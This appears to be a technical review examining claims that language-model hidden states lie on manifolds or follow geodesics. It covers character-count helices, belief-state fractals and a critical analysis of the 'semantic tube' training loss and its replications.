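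Robinson and colleagues argue that context can't permanently remove such irregularities. They consider sequences of separate token embeddings and rely on the lemma that if the product of a manifold and another space is a manifold, the other space is one too. The lemma is false in general. In 1959 the topologist R. H. Bing described a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such spaces are unusual, and the lemma may still hold for simple crossings.

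Robinson and colleagues also prove that irregularities in the embeddings carry over to the output of a "generic" transformer, but for Mistral 7B their condition requires at least 97 output positions taken together. A hidden state is a vector at one position, so the proof does not show that Mistral 7B's individual hidden states are irregular.

### The states of many texts

Mabrok estimated the dimension of hidden states in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, using about 1,800 states per layer from Wikipedia articles. In every model, the dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and fell towards the last layer. Mabrok traces this pattern to a study of image networks by Ansuini and colleagues (2019), which Valeriani and colleagues (2023) extended to transformers for proteins and images.

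The TWO-NN estimates of intrinsic dimension peaked between 19 and 22 across the models, although the hidden states had from 768 to 2,048 coordinates. A related estimator that uses more neighbours gave peaks of 23 to 30 and final-layer values of 11 to 17.

For 1,800 independent Gaussian points that vary equally in 768 dimensions, TWO-NN would estimate a dimension of only about 150, because there are far too few points to fill the space. The measured values are much lower, so the states are concentrated. But a flat Gaussian cloud with about 25 equal directions of variation would also give roughly 20. The dimension estimate is therefore consistent with a curved manifold but isn't evidence for one over a flat cloud.

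Mabrok also reports that small neighbourhoods are almost perfectly flat, with only about 0.001 percent of their variance outside the main local directions. This could indicate a smooth manifold, but it could also come from a few dimensions with very high variance, like those Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2, since these would dominate any neighbourhood. Repeating the measurement with all dimensions rescaled to equal variance would help distinguish these explanations.

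### The states of one text

A line drawn through the states of one text is one-dimensional by construction, so a more useful question is how densely the states fill the space around them. The correlation dimension measures this through the fraction $C(\varepsilon)$ of all pairs of points that are less than $\varepsilon$ apart. If

$$C(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\nu}$$

over a wide range of distances, then $\nu$ is the correlation dimension. Points evenly spaced along a gentle curve have $\nu = 1$.

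*Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2024) applies correlation dimension to language, and *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. A statistical manifold is a space whose points are probability distributions, such as a model's predictions for the next token. The path of a model's predictions is related to the path of its final-layer states, but distances along the two paths can be quite different.

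A low correlation dimension isn't evidence of a low-dimensional manifold, because even a random walk in thousands of dimensions can have a correlation dimension of $\nu = 2$. The typical distance between two points on the walk grows as the square root of the number of steps between them. The pairs within $\varepsilon$ step lengths of each other are therefore mostly those within about $\varepsilon^2$ steps, so the number of such pairs grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2$. Osborne and Provenzale described finite correlation dimensions in a wider class of random processes in 1989.

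Short texts also limit how large an exponent $\nu$ the method can measure. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of states. To follow the power law over a tenfold range of distances, the number of pairs within a given distance must grow by a factor of $10^\nu$, which is impossible for $\nu$ above about 5.7. A million tokens would raise the limit to about 11.7.

### A curve for the position in a line

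The best evidence for a manifold comes from states that track a single quantity. Some texts, such as emails and court rulings, have a maximum line length. To predict the line breaks in such a text, a model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although it receives text as tokens rather than characters.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They wrapped prose passages to widths between 15 and 150 characters, then averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a single twisting curve, which looks like a helix when plotted in the three directions where they vary most. Six directions account for 95 percent of their variance.

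A linear probe recovers the count almost perfectly after layer 1 ($R^2 = 0.985$), but the path of the states may still be curved, because a linear probe can recover the height of a point on a helix.

The curve affects the model's predictions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions containing the curve, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the next word was too long to fit. Replacing the average state for the true character count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

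Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a compromise. Placing 150 distinguishable counts on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors or so many dimensions. It also lets attention heads compare the current count with the line width by rotating the curve for one to match the curve for the other.

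If we wrap the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters, its first line is "Four score and seven years ago our". With one token per word, the character counts after each token are 4, 10, 14, 20, 26, 30 and 34. In these six directions, the path advances along the curve in short steps and returns to the start at the line break. This is one of the clearest cases of part of the hidden state moving smoothly as the model reads, at least within a line.

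The curve is made of averages, though, and individual states scatter around it. Gurnee and colleagues' probes for the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters, about the length of one hop. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined individual states in another model and found that, over counts from 20 to 300, an ideal helix explained only 18 percent of their variance. Fine-tuning the model to match the helix raised this to 34 percent and gave an average error of 7.3 characters. Fine-tuning it to break lines instead left the share almost unchanged, at 19 percent, but gave a smaller error of 4.6 characters, so a model can evidently break lines well without following the helix.

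### Why a quantity becomes a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a general theory that treats a feature, such as a date or a colour, as a set of values with distances between them. They assume that each value has its own direction in the hidden-state space and that this direction changes continuously with the value. A range of values then forms a curve, and a cycle such as the calendar forms a loop.

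They also assume that for nearby values, cosine similarity falls in proportion to the squared distance between them. If $\phi(z)$ is the direction for value $z$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\lVert\phi(z)-\phi(z')\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos\bigl(\phi(z),\phi(z')\bigr) \approx c\,d(z,z')^2$$

for some constant $c$. Small steps along the curve are therefore proportional to small changes in the value. Adding them up, length along the curve is proportional to the distance between values, however much the curve bends.

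Modell and colleagues tested this on the years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The years came in almost perfect order along the curve, but recent years were further apart than the theory predicts if distance is the number of years between them. The fit improved to a correlation of 0.99 when they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The rescaling is plausible, since people write more about the recent past. But they chose it after the simpler scale had failed, so the correlation is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it in advance.

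The theory assumes that directions change continuously with the value. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might happen. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the time between them. Each row of the co-occurrence table then repeats the row above, shifted by one place, and the table's principal components are sine and cosine waves. The longest waves arrange the months in a circle, and the shorter ones add ripples. For a scale with two ends, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve.

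Karkada and colleagues proved this for simple word-embedding models and found closely matching shapes in large language models. The months still formed a circle after they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, because the use of many other words also depends on the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

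Co-occurrence statistics don't directly explain the curve of character counts, because the counts are not words, but the compromise Gurnee and colleagues describe leads to the same mathematics. If the similarity between two counts depends only on their difference, and the model keeps only a few dimensions, the longest waves remain and the curve ripples.

### A correct path can jump at every token

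A character count grows by a few characters at a time, but other quantities that help with prediction change abruptly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied an artificial language with three letters, A, B and C. A hidden process with three states, one for each letter, produces the text. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its current state with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075.

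A reader sees only the letters, and the best possible prediction depends on the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. These three probabilities are the belief state, $\eta$. They add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. After a letter $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

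where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting $x$, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

Suppose the text is "ABC" and all three states are equally likely at first. After "A", the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The process may then change state, which changes the belief to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). Multiplying each entry by the probability that its state emits "B" gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and dividing by the total, 0.163, gives the belief after "AB".

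| Text so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.63 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.72 |
| ABC | 0.178 | 0.280 | 0.542 | 0.61 |

Each side of the triangle is 1.41 long, and every letter moves the belief by almost half that length. The path turns by 148 degrees at "A" and 101 degrees at "AB". Each point is the correct belief for the letters read so far, even though a path through random points would look much the same. A model that smoothed this path would therefore make worse predictions.

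The path is less jagged during a run of As. The probability of state 1 goes from 0.85 to 0.975 and then 0.988, so the steps shrink quickly. A single B would then bring the probability down to about 0.57.

The possible beliefs also form a fractal with gaps at every scale. After an "A", the probability of state 1 is at least 37 percent, whatever the belief was before, and the same holds for "B" with state 2 and "C" with state 3. So after the first letter, the belief can never return to the centre of the triangle, where all three probabilities are below 37 percent. This leaves a hole in the triangle, and each further letter copies the hole into a smaller part of it.

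A fractal like this is not a manifold, since it doesn't look like flat space however closely we zoom in. But all its points lie in a flat, two-dimensional triangle. Such states therefore "lie on a manifold" only if the phrase doesn't require them to fill it.

### What the trained model represents

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this language, with texts of up to ten letters, and fitted a linear map from its final hidden states to the correct beliefs. The mapped states reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the prefixes, the fitted map sent every state to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone doesn't produce the fractal.

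In this language, however, the next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief. For example, the probability of A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1. Any accurate model must represent the next-letter probabilities in some form, so the result doesn't show that the model tracks anything beyond those probabilities.

A second process distinguishes belief states from next-bit predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) far better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). This is good evidence that the model represents more than its prediction for the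 next bit. However, the match appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all layers, so an across-token trajectory, which uses one layer, would not show the full belief state.

The shape can also differ within a single layer. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found a different fractal after attention but before the feed-forward network. They attribute it to attention adding up a separate correction for each earlier letter. For "AB" in the process above, their formula gives (0.514, 0.630, −0.145), which can't be a set of probabilities because one number is negative. The feed-forward network then brings the sum close to the correct belief.

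### The search in natural text

Natural language has no known list of hidden states, so researchers can't compute the correct beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a hidden variable to text written by Gemma 2 2B. At each token, one of eight artificial influences slightly changed the model's word choice. The influences were arranged in a ring, and each lasted about 20 tokens on average before one of its two neighbours replaced it.

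A new model trained on this text tracked the correct belief moderately well, with an $R^2$ of 0.49 in its best layer. It identified the current influence 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal observer. But a control model, trained on text in which the influence could jump to any other, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test. So most of the first model's score comes from recognising the current influence from recent words, and only the 0.08 difference is evidence that it learned the ring.

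Jerpelea also averaged the hidden states for each influence, and the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. Jerpelea points out that this could happen because states keep some memory of the previous influence, which was always a neighbour of the current one. The same problem affects the grids of words that form in random-walk prompts. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change of influence, the ring no longer appeared in the two main directions. It still appeared in other directions, where the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519.

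In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief triangles and similar shapes in Gemma 2 9B, a model trained on ordinary text. If a shape represents a belief, a state's position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidates passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three random control groups did. Levinson rightly calls the evidence preliminary. With only three controls, the difference means little, because five passes assigned at random among the 16 groups would miss all the controls about 29 percent of the time.

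## The hypothesis that token sequences follow geodesics

A geodesic is a curve that runs as straight as its manifold allows. On a flat surface it is a straight line, and on a globe it is an arc of a great circle. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, propose that a text traces a geodesic as it grows token by token, and that a model's hidden states would do the same if the model made no errors. Their argument has five steps:

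1. A growing token sequence obeys a differential equation.
2. Solutions of such an equation never cross, so texts from different prompts stay apart.
3. A principle of least action makes these solutions geodesics on a smooth manifold.
4. The network is smooth, so it passes this shape on to the hidden states.
5. The error-free path of hidden states is therefore locally straight.

A training method based on this conclusion penalises crooked paths and improves accuracy on several tasks. The method is much better supported than the argument that motivated it.

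### A differential equation for text

A differential equation gives the velocity of a moving point at each position. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states don't follow one, because $h_{t+1}$ depends on the whole prefix and not only on $h_t$. They apply the equation to the token sequence $x_{\le t}$ instead. If the network $f$ computes the hidden state and $u$ turns that state into the next token, then adding a token changes the sequence by

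$$x_{\le t+1}-x_{\le t} = u(f(x_{\le t}))$$

This looks like the rule $z_{t+1}-z_t = g(z_t,t)$, which a computer uses to solve $dz/dt = g(z,t)$ approximately in steps of length 1.

The equation assumes that the prefix determines the next token. Huang and colleagues justify this by supposing that training has minimised the loss, but the smallest possible loss on natural text isn't zero. "The dog" can continue with "saw" or "barked", and both occur in the training data. A differential equation with a unique solution allows only one path from each point, but a text can continue in more than one way after almost every token.

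If a model always picks its most probable token, only one continuation is possible, but $u$ isn't continuous. The space of hidden states divides into regions, one for each token that can be the most probable, and $u$ jumps from one embedding to another at every border. A continuous function would have to pass through the points in between, which aren't tokens. Returning an average of the embeddings, weighted by probability, would make $u$ continuous, but the sequence would then contain a blend of "saw" and "barked" instead of a word.

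### Paths that never cross

Huang and colleagues rely on the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which says that a differential equation has exactly one solution through each starting point if $g$ is smooth enough. They infer that the trajectories of texts from different prompts can't meet, which in theory would rule out mode collapse, where different prompts lead to the same output.

Even when $g$ is smooth, trajectories that move in discrete steps can meet. For example, if $g(z) = -z$, the solutions of the differential equation that start at 1 and 2 approach zero but never meet. In the step-by-step version, $z_{t+1} = z_t - z_t = 0$, so every starting point reaches zero after one step. The differential equation approximates the steps well only when they are small, and adding a whole token isn't a small step.

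The continuous solutions also show that non-crossing would guarantee little. They never meet, but after 10 units of time they are only 0.00005 apart, which is too close to distinguish in practice.

Paths can stay separate without obeying a differential equation. A token sequence keeps its prompt, so two sequences that begin differently remain different. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prefixes almost surely have different final hidden states, and their proof makes no assumption about motion in time. Neither fact prevents mode collapse, because two distinct states can still produce the same next token. Often they should, since "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the French capital" have the same answer.

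Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger of crossing with two texts that begin similarly and both reach the word "researcher". A small error moves the hidden state from one path to the other, and the model attributes Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to someone else. They expect such errors to accumulate during generation like Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, so the typical deviation grows with the square root of the text's length.

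A transformer doesn't work this way. Huang and colleagues use last-layer states, which influence the rest of the text only through the token the model picks from them. If an error moves the state within the region where the model picks "researcher", the later text is unaffected and the error can't add to later ones. If the error changes the token, the text changes by a whole word.

### Every new token makes a right angle

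To treat a growing text as a moving point, Huang and colleagues give each token its own slot in a very long vector and fill the unused slots with zeros:

$$x_{\le t} = [x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t, 0, \dots, 0]$$

If each token has its own slot in the vector, adding a token is ordinary vector addition, as the differential equation requires. But in "The dog saw", adding "dog" changes only the second slot and adding "saw" changes only the third. The dot product of these two steps is zero, so the path turns by exactly 90 degrees, as it does at every token of every text, including gibberish.

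The path also isn't straight over longer stretches. If every embedding has length 1, the path of a 100-token text has length 100 but ends only 10 units from its start, the same ratio as a typical random walk. So the first half of the hypothesis, that the path is locally linear, is false for the arrangement that the derivation uses. A different arrangement might avoid the right angles, but the differential equation would then need a separate argument.

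### Least action without an action

In mechanics, the action of a path between two points is the total of a quantity called the Lagrangian, added up along the path. According to the principle of least action, the actual path makes the action stationary, which often means as small as possible. We need to know the Lagrangian to use this principle, but Huang and colleagues don't give one. They also hypothesise the principle rather than derive it.

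The choice matters because least action doesn't generally produce geodesics. A thrown ball obeys the principle and follows a parabola, since its Lagrangian includes gravity as well as motion. Only a particle free of other forces follows a geodesic. Di Sipio and colleagues, who do write out an action for the path of a token across layers, include a term for the training loss:

$$S = \int\left[\tfrac12\, g_{ij}\,\dot x^i\dot x^j + \lambda\,\mathcal L(x,t)\right]dt$$

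The first term measures motion, using the distance defined by $g_{ij}$. The path is a geodesic only if $\lambda = 0$, so that the loss has no effect on it. That seems the least likely case for a model trained to reduce its loss.

"Geodesic" also has no definite meaning without a specified way to measure distance, because any smooth curve that doesn't cross itself is a geodesic under some measure. *The Semantic Least-Energy Principle* (2026), another least-action proposal, does specify one, the Fisher–Rao metric, which is based on how much a model's output probabilities change. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that learned paths gradually approach stationary ones. A geodesic in the Fisher–Rao metric could look strongly curved in the hidden states' own coordinates.

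### Local straightness that every path satisfies

A smooth function is approximately linear at small scales, so a smooth network would turn a short straight segment into a nearly straight one. But it might not remove a corner. Two perpendicular input steps can come out at any angle, and the steps in the slot arrangement are all perpendicular. At one point Huang and colleagues require only that the network be Lipschitz continuous, which is a weaker condition than smoothness. The function sending $x$ to $(x, |x|)$ is Lipschitz continuous, and it bends a straight line by 90 degrees.

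Another problem is that a geodesic is nearly straight only over steps that are short compared with the manifold's bends. A great circle on Earth, for example, is almost straight over 1 kilometre but not over 10,000. Most of a hidden state is new at each token, so the steps between tokens may not be short enough.

The formal definition avoids this difficulty by not fixing a scale. A path $h^*$ is locally linear if there are numbers $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$ such that

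$$\lVert (h^*_r-h^*_s)_\perp\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for all tokens $s<r<t$ with $t-s\le\tau$. The symbol $\perp$ marks the part perpendicular to the straight line from $h^*_s$ to $h^*_t$. Because $\varepsilon$ can be any size, we can set it to the largest distance between two states, and then every path qualifies, including one through random points. Alternatively, we can set $\tau = 1$. No token lies strictly between two neighbours, so there is nothing left to check.

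This affects the main theorem too. Under that theorem, if the training penalty falls to zero, the actual path stays within roughly $\varepsilon$ of the error-free one. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as the whole cloud of states, this bound barely constrains the path.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that straight paths explain word analogies, such as the finding that the vector for "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" lies close to "Rome". If the words of "Paris to France is Rome to Italy" lie evenly spaced along a line, this arithmetic gives "Rome". But all differences between points on a line are parallel, so the direction from a capital to its country would be the same as the direction from France to Italy, and the model could not use direction to distinguish the two relations.

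### The semantic tube loss

The training method picks three random tokens $s<r<t$ and compares the displacement from $s$ to $r$ with the displacement from $r$ to $t$, using last-layer states:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{STP}} = 1-\cos(h_r-h_s,\; h_t-h_r)$$

The total loss is the usual next-token loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. The penalty adds very little computation, because training computes the three states anyway. Huang and colleagues call the region around the error-free path a semantic tube, and regard movement along it as signal and movement perpendicular to it as noise.

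If the three tokens are consecutive, the penalty is one minus the cosine of the turning angle. They are usually further apart, but the average cosine expected by chance is still 0 for a random walk and $-1/2$ for independent points.

| Path | Loss | Angle with the same cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0° |
| Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned with $\lambda = 0.08$ | 0.6 | 66° |
| Random walk | 1.0 | 90° |
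| Llama 3.2 1B after ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4 | 114° |
| Independent points | 1.5 | 120° |
| Full reversal | 2.0 | 180° |

The measured value of 1.4 is much closer to what independent points would give than to the 1.0 of Brownian motion, which Huang and colleagues say it resembles. Brownian motion drifts away from its starting point, whereas a value near 1.5 is typical of a path that fluctuates around a fixed average. The ordinary model shows no sign of the straight path that the hypothesis predicts.

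A perfectly straight path would in fact make good prediction impossible. *ControlJEPA* proves that if all of a text's states lie on one line, its predictions belong to a family with at most two parameters. The reason is simple. If $\alpha_t$ is the position along the line, the score of each token $i$ in the vocabulary has the form

$$\text{score}_i = a_i + \alpha_t b_i$$

Two straight lines cross at most once, so if another token overtakes "the" as the most probable next token, "the" can never regain first place as the path moves forward. A model with that restriction could not predict "the dog and the cat and the bird" well. What Huang and colleagues call noise must therefore contain much of the information that distinguishes one prediction from another.

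### Accuracy, and 16 times less data

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets. In two of them, NL-RX-SYNTH and NL-RX-TURK, the model has to write a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that matches an English description. The others cover school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (Spider), factual questions (NQ-Open) and everyday reasoning (HellaSwag). They also tested larger Llama models and five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from other families, and ran each setting with five random seeds. The tube loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning and than *LLM-JEPA*, their earlier method, which needs two versions of each example, such as a description and the matching code.

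The most striking result is on NL-RX-SYNTH, where models trained with the tube loss on one sixteenth of the data matched ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. Ordinary fine-tuning got clearly worse when the data was halved. The smaller runs made proportionally more passes over their data, 16 times as many for one sixteenth of the examples, so the tube loss reduced the number of examples needed but not the computation. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise, so a penalty that only discourages memorising could produce the same advantage.

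Huang and colleagues say their result violates scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and amount of training data. But the particular laws they claim it violates describe training from scratch on broad text, so a result about fine-tuning on one narrow, artificial dataset doesn't contradict them.

It also doesn't show that the tube removes noise. Huang and colleagues say they can't measure the signal-to-noise ratio directly, so they infer it from accuracy, using an inequality that sets a minimum error rate for a given ratio. A model whose error rate starts well above this minimum can improve without any change in the ratio, so better accuracy doesn't prove that noise has decreased.

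The suffix test was meant to show that the tube preserves diversity. Some regular expressions in NL-RX-SYNTH end in ".\*" and others end in the equivalent ".\*.\*". The first ending is 35 times as common in the training data.

| Training method | Accuracy on ".\*" | Accuracy on ".\*.\*" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.9% | 28.0% |
| LLM-JEPA | 68.9% | 32.0% |
| Semantic tube | 88.5% | 68.0% |

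The tube does best on both endings. Ordinary fine-tuning has low accuracy overall, but it is almost equally accurate on the two endings, so it shows no collapse towards the common one. The percentages for the rare ending are all multiples of 4, so there may have been as few as 25 test cases. The test also measures how well a model reproduces the dataset's exact wording, whereas the non-crossing argument concerns whether different prompts keep different outputs.

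### The most local version did worst

Huang and colleagues treat three other findings as confirmed predictions, though each has an ordinary explanation. The next-token loss levelled off while the tube loss kept falling, but we would expect that of any quantity that training directly reduces. A small weight on the tube loss worked best, as is usual for auxiliary losses. Adding a learned linear map between the two displacements made the results worse, which they take as a sign that the path is already straight and needs no map. But a learned map can lower the penalty without changing the states, which would weaken the penalty's effect on the model.

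The best weights were mostly between 0.01 and 0.08, but ranged from 0.0025 to 0.16. On NL-RX-SYNTH, the best weight was 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.01 for the 3-billion model and 0.0025 for the 8-billion one. Larger models may benefit from less straightening, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Huang and colleagues tuned the weight for each task but took the learning rate and number of passes from their earlier work, so the new method had one more setting to optimise than ordinary fine-tuning.

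The most direct way to encourage the local straightness in the hypothesis is to penalise the turning angle at every token. Huang and colleagues tried this, and it had the lowest accuracy of the four families of methods they compared. Every comparison was statistically significant. A poorly chosen weight may be partly responsible, since they show tuning curves for the weight in the other three families but not in this one. Still, the result deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because it suggests that the benefit comes from aligning displacements over longer stretches of text and not from making the path straight from one token to the next.

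### Noise around a hidden geodesic

Huang and colleagues have a reply to the loss of 1.4. The geodesic is the path the states would follow without errors, and ordinary training leaves the actual states scattered around it. In their notation,

$$h_t = h^*_t + \epsilon_t$$

where $h^*_t$ is the error-free state and $\epsilon_t$ the error. A crooked measured path is then what they would expect, and the tube loss is the remedy.

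This requires a lot of noise. If the error-free path is a straight line and the errors are independent, the formula for a noisy drift implies that, at a loss of 1.4, the movement along the line between two sampled tokens is only about 0.38 times the typical length of the noise. Noise would then make up about 93 percent of the squared displacement. Yet most of this noise can't be prediction error. When Huang and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the tube loss fell steadily over a wide range while the next-token loss stayed the same. If the perpendicular movement had been making predictions worse, reducing it should have lowered the next-token loss.

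One can test the reply by grouping the sampled triples by the distance between their tokens. Noise around a straight line matters less as the tokens get further apart, because the movement along the line grows and the noise doesn't. The loss should fall from 1.4 to about 1.2 if the typical gap doubles, and to about 0.7 if it quadruples. If the states instead fluctuate around a fixed average, the loss should rise towards 1.5.

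A defender could answer that the geodesic itself bends over long distances. Averaging several training runs would avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues have models fine-tuned from the same starting point with five different seeds. If the errors are independent from run to run, averaging the five states at each token would reduce the noise and lower the loss to about 1.1. If the loss stayed near 1.4, all five runs would share the same deviations. These could still be errors inherited from the original model, but a more natural interpretation is that they are part of how the model represents the text. Without a test like this, the hypothesis could not be disproved, because any crooked path can be described as a straight one plus noise.

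### Straightening can help even if paths aren't straight

Pushing a model towards straight paths could help even if its paths aren't naturally straight. Weight decay, a common training penalty, pushes a model's weights towards zero and often improves the model, although useful weights aren't zero. The tube loss could similarly help by limiting how freely the states can move during fine-tuning. Its success is even slight evidence against the claim that models already have straight paths, because a model whose path was already straight would gain nothing from the penalty.

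*ControlJEPA* is the main replication of the second claim. It compared the tube loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the same six datasets, using the same random seeds and the published settings. Its reported differences imply that the tube loss gained about 4 percentage points on GSM8K and 6 on NQ-Open. This confirms that the results are reproducible, but the set-up was too close to the original to show how widely they apply.

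*ControlJEPA* criticises the tube loss mainly for constraining only direction, which lets a path wander far from the line without a large penalty. It instead measures how far each state lies from the straight line between the ends of a passage, relative to the line's length, and penalises this deviation when it doesn't shrink quickly enough. This gained another 6 points on GSM8K and 4 on NQ-Open. But when the researchers required the deviation to shrink faster, accuracy fell to 28.7 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for the best setting. In the successful version, the line grew much longer while the states kept their components perpendicular to it, so the paths became straighter relative to the line's length without losing the information in those components.

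*Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026) reports a less favourable result. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 68.8 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning, 73.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.9 percent after fine-tuning with the tube loss on random tokens. With 1,319 questions, the 6-point gap between the fine-tuned models is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, although Yuan doesn't report repeated runs. The tube loss apparently had a weight of 1, over six times the largest value that Huang and colleagues found best for any task, so this isn't a failed replication of their work. The result is consistent with the collapse in *ControlJEPA*, and both suggest that a little straightening can help fine-tuning while a lot removes information the model needs.

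The evidence for a benefit also comes entirely from fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters. When King and colleagues penalised turning angles while training small models from scratch, the models with straighter trajectories predicted unseen text no better than normally trained ones.

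## What changes when the path is sampled by sentence or reasoning step

Many studies of reasoning keep only one hidden state per sentence, reasoning step or conversation turn, and join those points into a path. This drops the word-level changes that make the full token-by-token path so jagged. Because the sampled path is a different path, we can't compare its turning angles directly with those of the full one.

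### A wider spacing straightens some paths and not others

Suppose that each state is a steady drift of 0.2 per token plus independent noise with a typical length of 1. If we keep only every $m$th state, the drift between points grows to $0.2m$ and the noise stays the same. The formula for a noisy drift becomes

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{(0.2m)^2-1}{(0.2m)^2+2}$$

The path turns by 118 degrees if we keep every token, 90 degrees if we keep every fifth and 34 degrees if we keep every twentieth.

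A path without a steady drift can keep turning sharply however widely we space the points. In the earlier example, which combines a slow part that keeps 98 percent of its deviation at each token with an equal fast part, the mean turn is at least 114 degrees at every spacing, because by the time the slow part has moved far, it has also begun to return to its average.

Some studies average all the states in a sentence or step instead of picking one, which removes more of the noise:

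| Tokens per point | Steady drift, one state | Steady drift, average | Fluctuating context, one state | Fluctuating context, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118° | 118° | 119° | 119° |
| 5 | 90° | 55° | 117° | 110° |
| 20 | 34° | 8° | 115° | 93° |
| 100 | 7° | 1° | 118° | 107° |

Averaging can also change the turn expected by chance. Averages of separate blocks of independent states are still independent, so their path still turns by 120 degrees. But averaging a random walk over long blocks lowers its mean turn from 90 to about 76 degrees, because each step of the walk affects two successive differences between blocks. A turn of 80 degrees in a path of averaged states is therefore not evidence that the path has a direction.

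### Someone has to decide where a step ends

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) uses several rules to divide an answer into steps. Its program looks for numbered lines and for words such as "First" and "Next" at the start of a line or sentence. It accepts a marker only if the text after it looks like prose rather than a formula, and it ignores the weaker markers if the answer already has at least two numbered steps. Other reasonable rules would select different points on the path. *Geometry of Divergence* samples much more coarsely, taking one state at the last token of each user message.

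Sampling at the full stop that ends each sentence can also remove noise that sampling every twentieth token would leave in. If each state is a context vector plus a vector for the current token, the token vector is the same at every full stop and cancels from the steps between them. The exact position matters too, since *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* found the smallest turn at a sentence's last word and the largest update at the word after it.

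### Jumps between sentences

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, model reasoning as a drift with random disturbances. They recorded last-layer states at sentence boundaries in reasoning texts from eight models. This gave about 9,800 paths with 40,000 steps in total, or only about four steps per path.

One study reports that jumps between sentences are orders of magnitude longer than jumps between tokens, and concludes that sentences capture changes of meaning. A gap this large is hard to believe. A sentence's jump can't be longer than the sum of its token steps, so with 20 tokens per sentence the average jump can be at most about 20 times the average token step. Even that would require a perfectly straight path within each sentence. A random walk would give a ratio of about 4.5, and independent points a ratio of 1. Unless the sentences were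 extremely long, the two sets of jumps were probably on different scales. A longer jump also needn't reflect meaning, since even a random walk gets further in 20 tokens than in one.

Carson and Reisizadeh then dropped every jump of length 10 or less, in normalised units, to remove what they call jitter. This deletes the places where the path barely moves, so the model seems to move substantially at every sentence. Dropping short jumps wouldn't make a noisy path straighter, because among independent points a long step usually crosses from one side of the cloud to the other, and the next step tends to come back. After a step 1.4 times the typical length, the expected turn is about 129 degrees instead of 120.

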